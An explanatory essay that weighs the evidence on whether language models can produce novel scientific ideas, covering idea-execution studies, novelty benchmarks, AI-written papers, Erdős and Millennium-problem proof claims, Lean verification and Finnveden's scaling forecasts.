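| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
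| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost more points than the human ideas on all four scores, and each difference is statistically significant. Reviewers of the proposals could only predict effectiveness. On that score, the AI ideas lost 1.88 points and the human ideas lost 0.05 (p = 0.003 for the difference).

Human ideas ended up ahead on every score, but none of the final differences is significant when each idea counts once (p = 0.27 for effectiveness). When each review counts separately, the human lead is significant for effectiveness, excitement and the overall score. Counting by idea is safer, because four or five reviews of the same project are not independent. The AI ideas clearly lost their early lead, but it is still uncertain whether the human ideas were better.

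Chance may also explain part of the drop. The 24 AI ideas were first rated unusually high for expected effectiveness, at 6.00 compared with about 5.5 for AI ideas in general, while the 19 human ideas were rated a little below the human average of 5.1. If the AI ideas happened to get generous reviewers, new reviewers would tend to rate them lower. If chance fully explained both groups' departures from their averages, it would account for about 0.8 of the 1.8-point difference between the two drops. That would still leave about 1 point, compared with the AI ideas' original lead of 0.8 in novelty on the same scale.

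### What only the finished project showed

Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine its results, and many assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI-generated idea for reducing social bias would deserve publication anywhere if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Once the ideas had been carried out, nearly all the reviewers considered the measured performance. One AI-generated idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", performed not much better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

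Reviewers of the finished projects also found problems largely unrelated to whether the method worked. One AI idea needed a great deal of computing power, and another project compared its method only with the simplest alternatives. Reviewers could have raised some of these points about the proposals, which included the experiment plan, but they rarely did.

AI proposals also tended to call for more work than anyone could finish in three months. One included having native speakers of several languages judge a model's cultural sensitivity, which reviewers had found exciting. The researcher who carried it out had to use a language model as the judge, and a reviewer then complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. Six AI ideas, and no human ones, lost a planned human evaluation in this way. Si and colleagues excluded all six from the analysis and still found significantly larger drops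 in scores for the AI ideas.

Even the novelty score of the AI ideas fell by a point, although testing a method does not change how new it is. Perhaps reviewers can see more easily from a full paper how little a method adds to existing ones. A proposal can also sound new because of its vocabulary, which matters less once reviewers can read the code.

The two studies are much more direct evidence for Finnveden's claim than any science exam, because the task was to come up with new ideas, which people then tested. But both studies cover only small ideas in a single field, from a 2024 model. The human ideas are also a modest standard, with an average overall score below 4 out of 10 after execution. The model did reasonably well against that standard, so the results don't support the view that language models couldn't produce any usable ideas.

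### Proposals that were already published

An expert may call a method novel simply because she hasn't read the paper that introduced it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025) tested for this in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* by having 13 experts look for existing work that matched 50 AI-written research documents, rather than rate the documents' novelty.

They judged that 24% of the documents either reworded published methods or borrowed heavily from them. The figure is 36% if claims that nobody could verify are included. One of the cases is a proposal that Si and colleagues had presented as an example of their agent's output. Automatic plagiarism detectors did badly at catching such cases because the overlap is in the method, not the wording.

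Gupta and Pruthi also asked the source papers' authors to check the comparisons. These authors did not always agree with the experts, and in four cases they lowered the similarity score by two points or more. People who search specifically for a match will also find more matches than people who are asked for a general impression. Human researchers reinvent published methods too, so we can't conclude from the 24% alone that the model does it more often.

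The first study partly addresses the objection. Its reviewers looked for earlier work, and 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that a method wasn't new. The AI ideas still received higher novelty scores. But reviews took 32 minutes on average, which is too short for a thorough search. The agent had also read titles and abstracts of related papers just before writing, which could have helped it avoid repeating earlier work or led it to do so.

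Overlap on this scale could erase the AI ideas' lead in novelty. Suppose 24% of the AI ideas deserved a 2 for novelty but had received the AI average of 5.64. Correcting them would lower that average by 0.24 × 3.64, or about 0.87 points, to 4.77. That is just below the human average of 4.84, assuming none of the human ideas needed the same correction.

### Scoring originality automatically

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, and spending a hundred hours carrying out each idea is far more so. Developers who want to compare many systems therefore use automatic scores. *LiveIdeaBench* gives a model a scientific keyword and asks for ideas, which other language models score for originality, feasibility and clarity. Because these judges rely on their training data, they will rate an obscure paper's method as original if that data didn't include the paper. A judge trained on a great many papers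 may also rate every sensible proposal as unoriginal.

*Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a judge that searches the literature. The judge retrieves ten related papers for each idea and estimates, from 0 to 10, how much of the proposed method researchers have already applied to the same problem. The novelty score is 10 minus that overlap. This is a better test of novelty, but it depends on the search finding the right ten papers, and it doesn't measure whether an idea is sensible. A proposal to assign hospital beds by star sign would probably score very well. The nurse who suspected that the lift was keeping her patients awake might lose points because others have studied noise in hospitals.

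The two judges can rank the same systems differently. Yu and colleagues compared five ways of getting ideas from GPT-5.4. Without a literature search, ideas from a single plain request scored 6.38 for originality, and those from the idea stage of a system called The AI Scientist scored 4.69. With the search, The AI Scientist came out slightly ahead, 5.81 to 5.36. It also had by far the highest feasibility score, 7.90, while the agent from Si's first study was the most original and the least feasible. Of the five methods, the more original ones generally scored lower on feasibility, so a benchmark that reports only originality tends to favor methods whose ideas are harder to carry out.

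A third approach gives a model the literature up to some date and checks how closely its ideas resemble what researchers published afterwards. The later papers add information that nobody had when the model was trained, but the comparison measures how well the model predicts what researchers will do next, and researchers often take the obvious next step. If nobody publishes on hospital lifts in the following two years, the nurse's idea scores nothing, even if patients in the quieter beds do recover faster. Ideas that are years ahead of the field score lowest, though they are the most important ones for a test of novelty to find.

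All three methods could still be useful if their scores correlated with the value of the ideas, but so far there is little sign that they do. Scores from the judges in Yu and colleagues' work had a correlation of only 0.36 to 0.39 with the expert ratings from Si's first study, and the researchers had used the same ratings to develop the literature-search judge, which may have inflated its result. The expert ratings are themselves a poor guide, since Si and colleagues found that in most cases they correlated only weakly with the scores after execution, and the correlation was negative for the excitement of AI ideas.

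Judges that read only the text can also prefer an idea that nobody has tried. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reported a blind comparison of 26 pairs, each containing an idea as researchers had carried it out and an untested rewrite. The judge rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and letting it search the literature did not prevent this. Nobody ran the rewrites, so some may really have been better. But the version that was carried out had usually changed in response to experiments, and a judge that sees only the final text can't tell which odd-looking details are there because a simpler version failed. Li and Chen propose recording every step from the first idea to the last, with the evidence behind each change, and judging the whole path.

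More detailed feedback doesn't remove the problem either. *ScholarEval* (Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches the literature for each part of a proposal and reports whether similar methods have worked. In a test on 117 ideas from four sciences, its reports covered more of the points raised by human reviewers than those of rival systems did. A scientist might well want such a report before starting a long project. But the test measures agreement with reviewers, and the less an idea resembles earlier work, the less the literature can help predict whether it will succeed.

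Carrying ideas out automatically comes closer to measuring their value. Yu and colleagues gave the ideas from each system to the same experiment agent, which tried to improve results on machine-learning and biomedical tasks. Their own system, which builds ideas from a map of concepts in published papers, won the most comparisons among the AI methods. Because the agent was the same for every system, the ideas probably made some difference. However, these tasks come with a dataset and a measure of success, so an idea can win only by improving its score on a measure that somebody else chose. The results exclude one biomedical task, on which five of the seven entries had a perfect score, because its data revealed the answers.

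### Two unpublished papers

Developers have also submitted AI-written papers to conferences. One system, The AI Scientist-v2, produced three papers for an ICLR workshop in 2025, and one of them scored above the acceptance threshold. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an acceptance like this is weak evidence. Papers are now cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. Conference decisions also depend partly on chance. When NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

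Kirgis and colleagues instead gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet public. The agents could not look up the findings, and the papers' authors, who had worked on the questions for months, were unusually well placed to judge the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the tabular data a model receives no longer resembles the data it was built for. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, extra money for experiments, and open access to the web.

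The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, rented and repaired computing equipment, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable writing. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

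The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the data and experiments poorly chosen and the writing almost impossible to follow, though they found a few results of minor interest. Researchers already knew that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. One agent found that training it on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

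Both authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. When those hypotheses ran into difficulties, the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data and moved on to something less ambitious. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting changed data, and when they failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no method of this kind could work. Its reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap".

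Better feedback would not obviously have helped, because the agents already had plenty. Each could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which never once recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. As with Sonnet's one-contract rule in YC-Bench, the necessary information was there and the agent did not act on it. (The AI reviewer may not deserve much credit. It saw only bad papers, so it might have rejected a good one too.)

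Kirgis and colleagues also gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's harness. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the earlier one had mostly used artificial changes. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. The weaknesses were otherwise much the same, so they were probably not specific to Claude or OpenClaw.

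The design has an obvious bias, since the graders knew that a machine had written the papers and already favoured one answer to the question. The team acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at runaway speed. It has released the reviews and much of the underlying record so that others can check its interpretation. A harder problem is that no human researcher attempted the same questions in six days. The original research took months, and most papers that people submit to NeurIPS are rejected too.

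Two failures are also too few to show how often such agents would succeed. An agent that could answer half of all questions like these would still fail on both a quarter of the time, and one that could answer 78% would fail on both about one time in 20. The logs are more informative than the two grades, because both runs show a promising start, a hasty test and then a retreat. That makes it plausible that these models have a general weakness in developing ideas, as opposed to proposing them, though finding out how general it is would take many more questions. The engineering result needs less caution, because one success is enough to show that agents can carry a research project through six days of experiments.

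## Scientific problems whose answers nobody knew

Reviewers can argue for a long time over whether a research proposal is new, but they have less to argue about when a system solves an open problem. If nobody has ever solved the problem, a model can't have read the solution during training, so a system that produces a correct one has found something people did not know. Exam questions can't test for this because somebody already knows the answers.

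However, the problem must actually be unsolved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found existing research that solved them. The mathematician Thomas Bloom had listed the problems as open on his website, but this meant only that he knew of no solution.

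### Solving a problem and finding one

Problem 1 on Bloom's site, which Erdős posed in 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller, at about 44% of 2⁴ instead of 50%. Erdős thought that the largest of *n* numbers could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians later found sets in which it was about 22%. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that the largest number can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

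Astra solved a problem posed by Erdős, who had seen that a simple property of whole numbers was worth decades of work. It built its sets from a series of matrices (tables of numbers), and if mathematicians can use that construction on other problems, Astra will also have invented a useful method. Forming a theory is different from both solving a problem and posing one, because a theory connects facts that had seemed unrelated and often changes which questions people ask. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, connected the fall of an apple with the motion of the moon.

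A solution, a method, a question or a theory can each be a novel scientific idea, but being good at producing one kind doesn't imply being good at the others. Solving posed problems is by far the easiest to test. A computer can check a proof, whereas it may take years to find out whether a method, question or theory is any good. But some mathematicians don't regard proving things as the hard part. Daniel Litt, for example, often finds it much harder to work out which intermediate results he needs than to prove them.

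### Sixty-eight problems and $300 each

An announced success is hard to interpret if nobody reports the failures. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed the list of problems in advance. From the 652 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, Bloom chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark turns them into 68 conjectures, and a model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

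Epoch AI, where Adamczewski works, tested five models. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

With so few successes, the 95% interval for Astra's score runs from about 0.4% to 10%, and a difference of two problems could easily be due to chance. Repeat attempts are more convincing evidence, and Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results of all Astra's attempts, including extra ones with larger budgets and different settings.

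| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

In the scored run, Astra solved problems 74 and 126, and the other four models failed both. Astra solved them again in all eight extra attempts, always for less than $300, so luck probably doesn't explain its lead on these two.

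The score depends on the budget. Astra also disproved problem 1 during the scored run, but the solution cost $405, too much to count. The five solutions together took over $220,000 of computing, or about $44,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each in the scored run. Some of that money went to solving the same problems repeatedly. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 other problems without solving any.

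A pass on this benchmark is very strong evidence, but a failure is much weaker evidence because a model may find a correct argument and run out of money before writing it in Lean. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about distances between points, with a written proof of 18 pages. A later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite.

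A correct solution may contain little that is new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods, one that everyone had missed. After a first, superficial look, they think that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 use three distinct arguments, and that its four proofs of problem 126 also use three. Even if that count is right, experts will need time to judge how original the arguments are.

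Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, including Astra's five. Many of the other solutions came from a large release by OpenAI that month. The page counts solutions by anyone, at any cost, so the 17 are not a benchmark score.

### Navier–Stokes in 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians could not determine whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had shown that such a fluid can.

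OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the solution as a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming thinner and faster. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force acts on it, which the official problem allows. About 10,000 copies of the model worked on the problem at once as agents, exchanging 2.7 million messages, and reached a proof after about 88 hours. Astra needed another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean version. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI's researchers put the cost at millions of dollars.

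People steered the agents but, according to OpenAI, did not supply the proof. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem. When one group solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, people moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these on. The result is therefore stronger evidence of what a very large, managed system can do than of what one model would do alone.

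OpenAI had also heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. The rumour was useful even without any details of a proof, because people who hear that a problem has been solved will search longer for a solution than people who suspect there isn't one.

OpenAI later realised that the rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had shown that solutions of the Euler equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) reports that they published Lean versions of this and two related results. The blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) traces their approach to a research programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started.

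Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge had been using a particular method on a related problem, according to Scientific American. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It recognises their priority on the Euler problem with an outside force, while its own Euler result was for a fluid without such a force. But OpenAI cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models.

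A problem can be unsolved in every published source while part of the solution is already in somebody's conversation with a chatbot. Training a model on that conversation would be an unusual kind of contamination. Outsiders cannot check for this while the model and its training data remain private.

### What a formal proof guarantees

When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the definitions and a few basic axioms, barring a fault in Lean itself. Nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof, though someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original question. Suppose we want a proof that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, and someone carelessly defines "prime" so that it includes every odd number. Any even number is 1 plus an odd number, so the statement becomes trivial and Lean will accept a proof of it.

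Epoch AI uses a checker that requires the submission to prove exactly the statement on file, to keep a model from changing the question. Of the 68 statements, 50 came from a library that Google DeepMind maintains. An AI system translated the other 18 into Lean, and Bloom checked that they matched the original problems.

A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). Astra used the correct factorisation in the Lean version, and Lean accepted it even though the written proof was wrong.

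They then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code. One step in the paper limits the size of certain derivatives (rates of change) of one function by using derivatives of another. The paper claims that derivatives of the second function up to order *m* + 4 are enough to limit those of order *m* in the first, while the closest Lean version uses derivatives up to order *m* + 5. The Lean result is weaker, so it does not confirm the paper's claim. For another step, about pressure, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantially different argument.

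Bastounis and his colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, and OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. In September the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he did not think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper.

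The mismatch changes little about whether an AI system solved the problem, but it matters more for what other people can learn from the solution. Mathematicians look for ideas in the paper, not in the code, and someone who reuses one of the paper's intermediate results may wrongly assume that Lean has checked it.

### How many of the 4,000 problems did the model solve?

In August OpenAI published ten results by Astra on long-standing problems, and each result cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noticed that OpenAI did not report how many problems it had paid to attempt without finding a solution. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged failed attempts at other major problems, but the company did not disclose how many.

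OpenAI disclosed more on 6 October, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results, and that the repository gives the number of problems posed to the model as roughly 4,000. It is tempting to divide the two:

372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

This is not a success rate, because a family does not always correspond to one problem. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, and it might answer several of the 4,000 problems or only part of one. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the release as including both solutions and progress. If a third of the families contained only partial progress and each of the others solved one problem, the model would have solved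 248 problems, or 6.2% of the 4,000.

The true rate could also be higher than 9.3%. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. If the model had also solved 400 problems that OpenAI considered too minor to publish, and each family solved one problem, the rate would be 772 out of 4,000, or 19.3%. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 gives a similar figure, but it counts some results more than once.

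Even with an accurate success rate, we could infer little about other problems unless we knew how OpenAI chose the 4,000. They could be a fair sample of open problems, or problems that looked promising for a machine. OpenAI's advisory group of mathematicians recommends that companies publish how they select problems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. The group also warns against giving selected experts early access to results, partly because this can bias which results get attention.

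The average published result used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If all 4,000 problems took that long, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours per family, which is still very little. But OpenAI has not released the prompts or the time spent on each problem. It told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

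Some of the manuscripts contained errors. Mint, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three on 7 October because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, assumptions or citations. These 17 are 2.4% of the release, but that is a poor estimate of the error rate because hardly anyone could have read most of the papers by then. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI acknowledges that the others may contain errors.

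### Three more claims and who has checked them

On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results. One is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread. According to OpenAI, the proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture grew out of a puzzle about turning an infinitely thin needle around in as little space as possible, and mathematicians had proved it in up to three dimensions. OpenAI published the manuscript, but the available reports mention no completed outside check.

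Another result contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns puzzles where many on-off switches must be set to satisfy many conditions, each involving only a few switches. Trying every setting of *n* switches takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis implies that even the best method takes time that grows exponentially with *n*, but OpenAI's proof describes a method whose time grows more slowly. Most experts had believed the hypothesis, so a model that merely repeated their opinion would have supported it.

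The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes OpenAI as saying it verified this result in Lean. The company released the written proof and the code. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, are leading a group with Ryan Williams that will examine and explain the result.

OpenAI's third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. To solve the Millennium problem, mathematicians must show that the theory is mathematically sound and that it predicts no massless particles (the "mass gap"). OpenAI claims to have shown only the first. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that OpenAI convened a committee of five outside physicists, which said on 10 November that it was satisfied.

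The physicists had checked that the formal statement matched the problem, and they published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long. The committee said it did not claim "to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, which remained private. People may therefore have good reason to believe a theorem is true long before they understand why.

### Whose idea was it?

We can apportion credit for a discovery by asking what would be missing without each contributor. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, finds Balaban's programme very complex but sees no obvious obstacle in it, and believes ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, people had posed the question and found the general approach, and the model completed an enormous amount of work that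 almost nobody was willing or able to do. The model may also have invented new methods, but only someone who understands the proof can tell.

Witten knows of no comparable starting point for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is a long way off. If a model solved the problem soon, that would be better evidence that AI can invent a method where people have none.

Credit is harder to assign in laboratory science, because a computer cannot check a hypothesis about bacteria, and the people who can test it have often helped to shape it. In 2025 Google presented its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that proposes and ranks hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread among different species of bacteria. His team's still-unpublished answer was that the DNA uses tails from various viruses that infect bacteria, and the system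 ranked this explanation first.

The system could not have read the finished answer, but part of the idea was already available in a 2023 paper by Penadés's team about how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The system deserves credit for getting from the published work to the new hypothesis, and the team deserves credit for the earlier work, for recognizing that the question was worth asking, and for the experiments that showed the hypothesis was right.

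A similar question arose in September 2026, when Anthropic announced an enzyme system that Claude had helped to discover, and a group in Copenhagen described its own four years of work on it. How much credit Claude deserves depends on what information it had. If it started from the group's unpublished findings, it may have supplied the last step in their discovery. If it reached the same conclusion from public sources alone, it did much more, even though the group had started years earlier. A complete record of Claude's inputs, the group's dated notes and the order of the experiments would help show which happened.

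Researchers could also rerun the system without one of the contributions, for example by removing the 2023 paper from the papers available to the AI co-scientist or withholding the Euler solution from the Navier–Stokes agents. If the system still finds the answer, that contribution was not necessary. A failure is less informative, because the system might also have failed on a second attempt with every contribution included. Each version would therefore need several runs, which is affordable for a $200 proof but not for one that costs millions. Removing a paper from a search tool is also not enough if the model was trained on it.

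### Models that know only the past

A cleaner way to remove later knowledge is to train a model only on text written before a discovery. FrontierMath Erdős already allows a modest version of this. Nobody had solved any of its 68 problems by June 2026, and as of 29 October, no model that Epoch AI had tested had a published training cut-off later than that June. The 17 problems that people or machines have since solved are therefore still a fair test for those models, and we now know they can be solved. For newer models, Epoch AI can leave out any problem whose solution appeared before the model's cut-off.

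With a much earlier training cut-off, researchers could test whether a model can devise a new theory. By 1900 astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit departed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted. Some had proposed an unseen planet, which was reasonable because a similar argument had led to the discovery of Neptune. In 1915 Einstein explained the difference with general relativity, a new theory of gravity. If a model trained only on text from before, say, 1905 worked out general relativity from what was known about Mercury, that would be very strong evidence of originality, because the theory could not have been in its training data.

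Such a model would be hard to build. There is far less text from before 1905 than today's models learn from, so a failure might show only that the model was poorly trained. Later knowledge can also leak in through a modern preface, a misdated document or a footnote in a reprinted book, and even one sentence about curved space could invalidate the test.

The researchers' questions could also give away part of the answer. If they ask only about Mercury, they have already picked out the small discrepancy that turned out to matter from many that had ordinary explanations. A fairer test would give the model a list of puzzles from the period and let it choose which to pursue. The list should include some that needed no new theory, such as the irregular orbit of Uranus, which Neptune's gravity explained. Otherwise, a model that proposed a new law of physics for every discrepancy would seem as insightful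 as Einstein whenever it happened to be right.

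## Extrapolations and forecasts for larger language models

Finnveden left open that massive scaling might bring long-term planning, deep understanding of people and novel scientific ideas. Tests can't check this yet, because they can only measure systems that exist. A forecast needs to predict benchmark scores from computation, and then predict abilities from those scores. Finnveden worked out the first step in detail.

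### From prediction loss to scores

OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes for the GPT-3 paper, all on the same 300 billion tokens. The small models received far more text than they needed, which made them unusually good for their size, so plotting scores against size would have understated how much scores improve with size. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plots scores against loss instead, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.2, about that of a model the size of GPT-2, corresponds to a typical probability of 11%.

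To put different tests on one scale, Finnveden converted each score to

(score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Where he had a human score, he set the maximum about five points above it. For Winogrande, the maximum is 99% and chance is 50%, so GPT-3's 77.7% becomes 27.7 / 49, or 57%. He then averaged the tests within each of 11 categories, which kept the ten arithmetic tests from dominating the result.

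He fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve that is steepest at 50% to the results. He trusted the S-shaped curve more, though he thought it was more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it. With so few points past the middle, nobody could tell where the curve would bend.

The last step converts loss to computation. OpenAI had published a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters, *N*, and the number of training tokens, *D*. Under that formula, *D* should grow as N^0.74. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so computation grows as N^1.74, and 10,000 times the computation is enough to train a model about 200 times as large.

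Finnveden concluded that near-top scores would require at least 1,000 times more computation. He thought an increase of 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough, which would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. He expected better software and cheaper hardware to reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

### Three later models on the same curves

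The first check on the extrapolations came in 2022 with Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* reports that PaLM's average performance was right on the S-curves. PaLM beat the trend on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, matched it on common sense and reading, and fell below it on pronoun puzzles, story endings and trivia. Finnveden drew little from the average because its weighting was arbitrary and because two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above the trend.

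The formula for loss had also turned out to be wrong. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that data should grow in proportion to model size. It estimated the part of the loss that more training could remove as

406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For PaLM, the first term is about 0.04 and the second about 0.19. Most of its avoidable loss came from training on too little text, so a smaller model trained on more data would have reached a lower loss with the same computation.

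Finnveden redrew the curves with the new formula in 2023 and added PaLM 2 and GPT-4. PaLM 2 was again close to the trend, though he relied on leaked figures for its size and data. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of his more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4's average on these four was also on trend. It did better than expected on ARC, a set of school science questions, worse on Winogrande and on a reading test with arithmetic, and about as expected on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likely ending of a scene.

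The average score fell on the line in all three checks, which is a respectable record for a method that starts from eight models in one paper. However, scores on individual tests were sometimes above and sometimes below the predictions, and Finnveden had to estimate each new model's position on the horizontal axis. The checks also covered only the first step, from computation to scores.

### Does planning need a larger model, or only longer training?

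Finnveden's bridge from short tests to long tasks was Ajeya Cotra's framework, which she announced in 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines* with a warning that its numbers were still in flux. It keeps the number of parameters about the same for short and long tasks, and multiplies the cost of training by the horizon length, *H*:

training computation ∝ N × D × H

*H* is counted in tokens, at about four per second of human time. If it takes an eight-hour day to tell whether a change to the model helped, training takes 115,200 times as much compute as it would if one token were enough. For the café couple's first year, the factor is about 126 million. On this view, a model that matches people on short tasks is already large enough to plan, and the obstacle is the compute needed for enough practice. Finnveden's curves reached near-top scores at about Cotra's median number of parameters, which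 he took as some support for her estimate. But her 80% interval ran from 300 billion parameters to a billion billion, so many other results would also have fitted her estimate.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested part of the assumption on a toy task built from images of handwritten digits. Changing the horizon mostly changed a multiplier in the relationship between computation and the best model size, rather than the exponent, which is roughly what Cotra had assumed. But the multiplier was not proportional to the horizon. Hilton explains in a comment on *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* that the number of samples needed is a fixed amount that depends on the task plus an amount that grows with the horizon. If the fixed part is a million samples and each step of horizon adds 10,000, going from one step to 100 raises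 the total from 1.01 million to 2 million, so it roughly doubles instead of growing a hundredfold. However, the toy task did not include sparse rewards, and a café owner gets very few clear signals in a year, which could raise the number of samples needed.

Developers trained the systems of 2026 with far less compute than Cotra's multiplier implies. A 40-hour horizon multiplies training compute by 576,000, so training even a model of GPT-3's size would take about 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations. That is thousands of times the 5 × 10²⁵ that *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) gives as an estimate for GPT-5. Yet GPT-6 Astra can reportedly finish software tasks that take people a working week.

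One explanation is that skill at short steps transfers to long tasks, in which case learning to plan would require much less training compute than Cotra feared. The other is that these tasks only look long, because feedback on software arrives so often that the horizon in Cotra's sense may be minutes. The second explanation fits the evidence better, because the same generation of systems does much worse when feedback is slow or ambiguous. If it is correct, nobody has yet tested her assumption on the kind of planning Finnveden had in mind.

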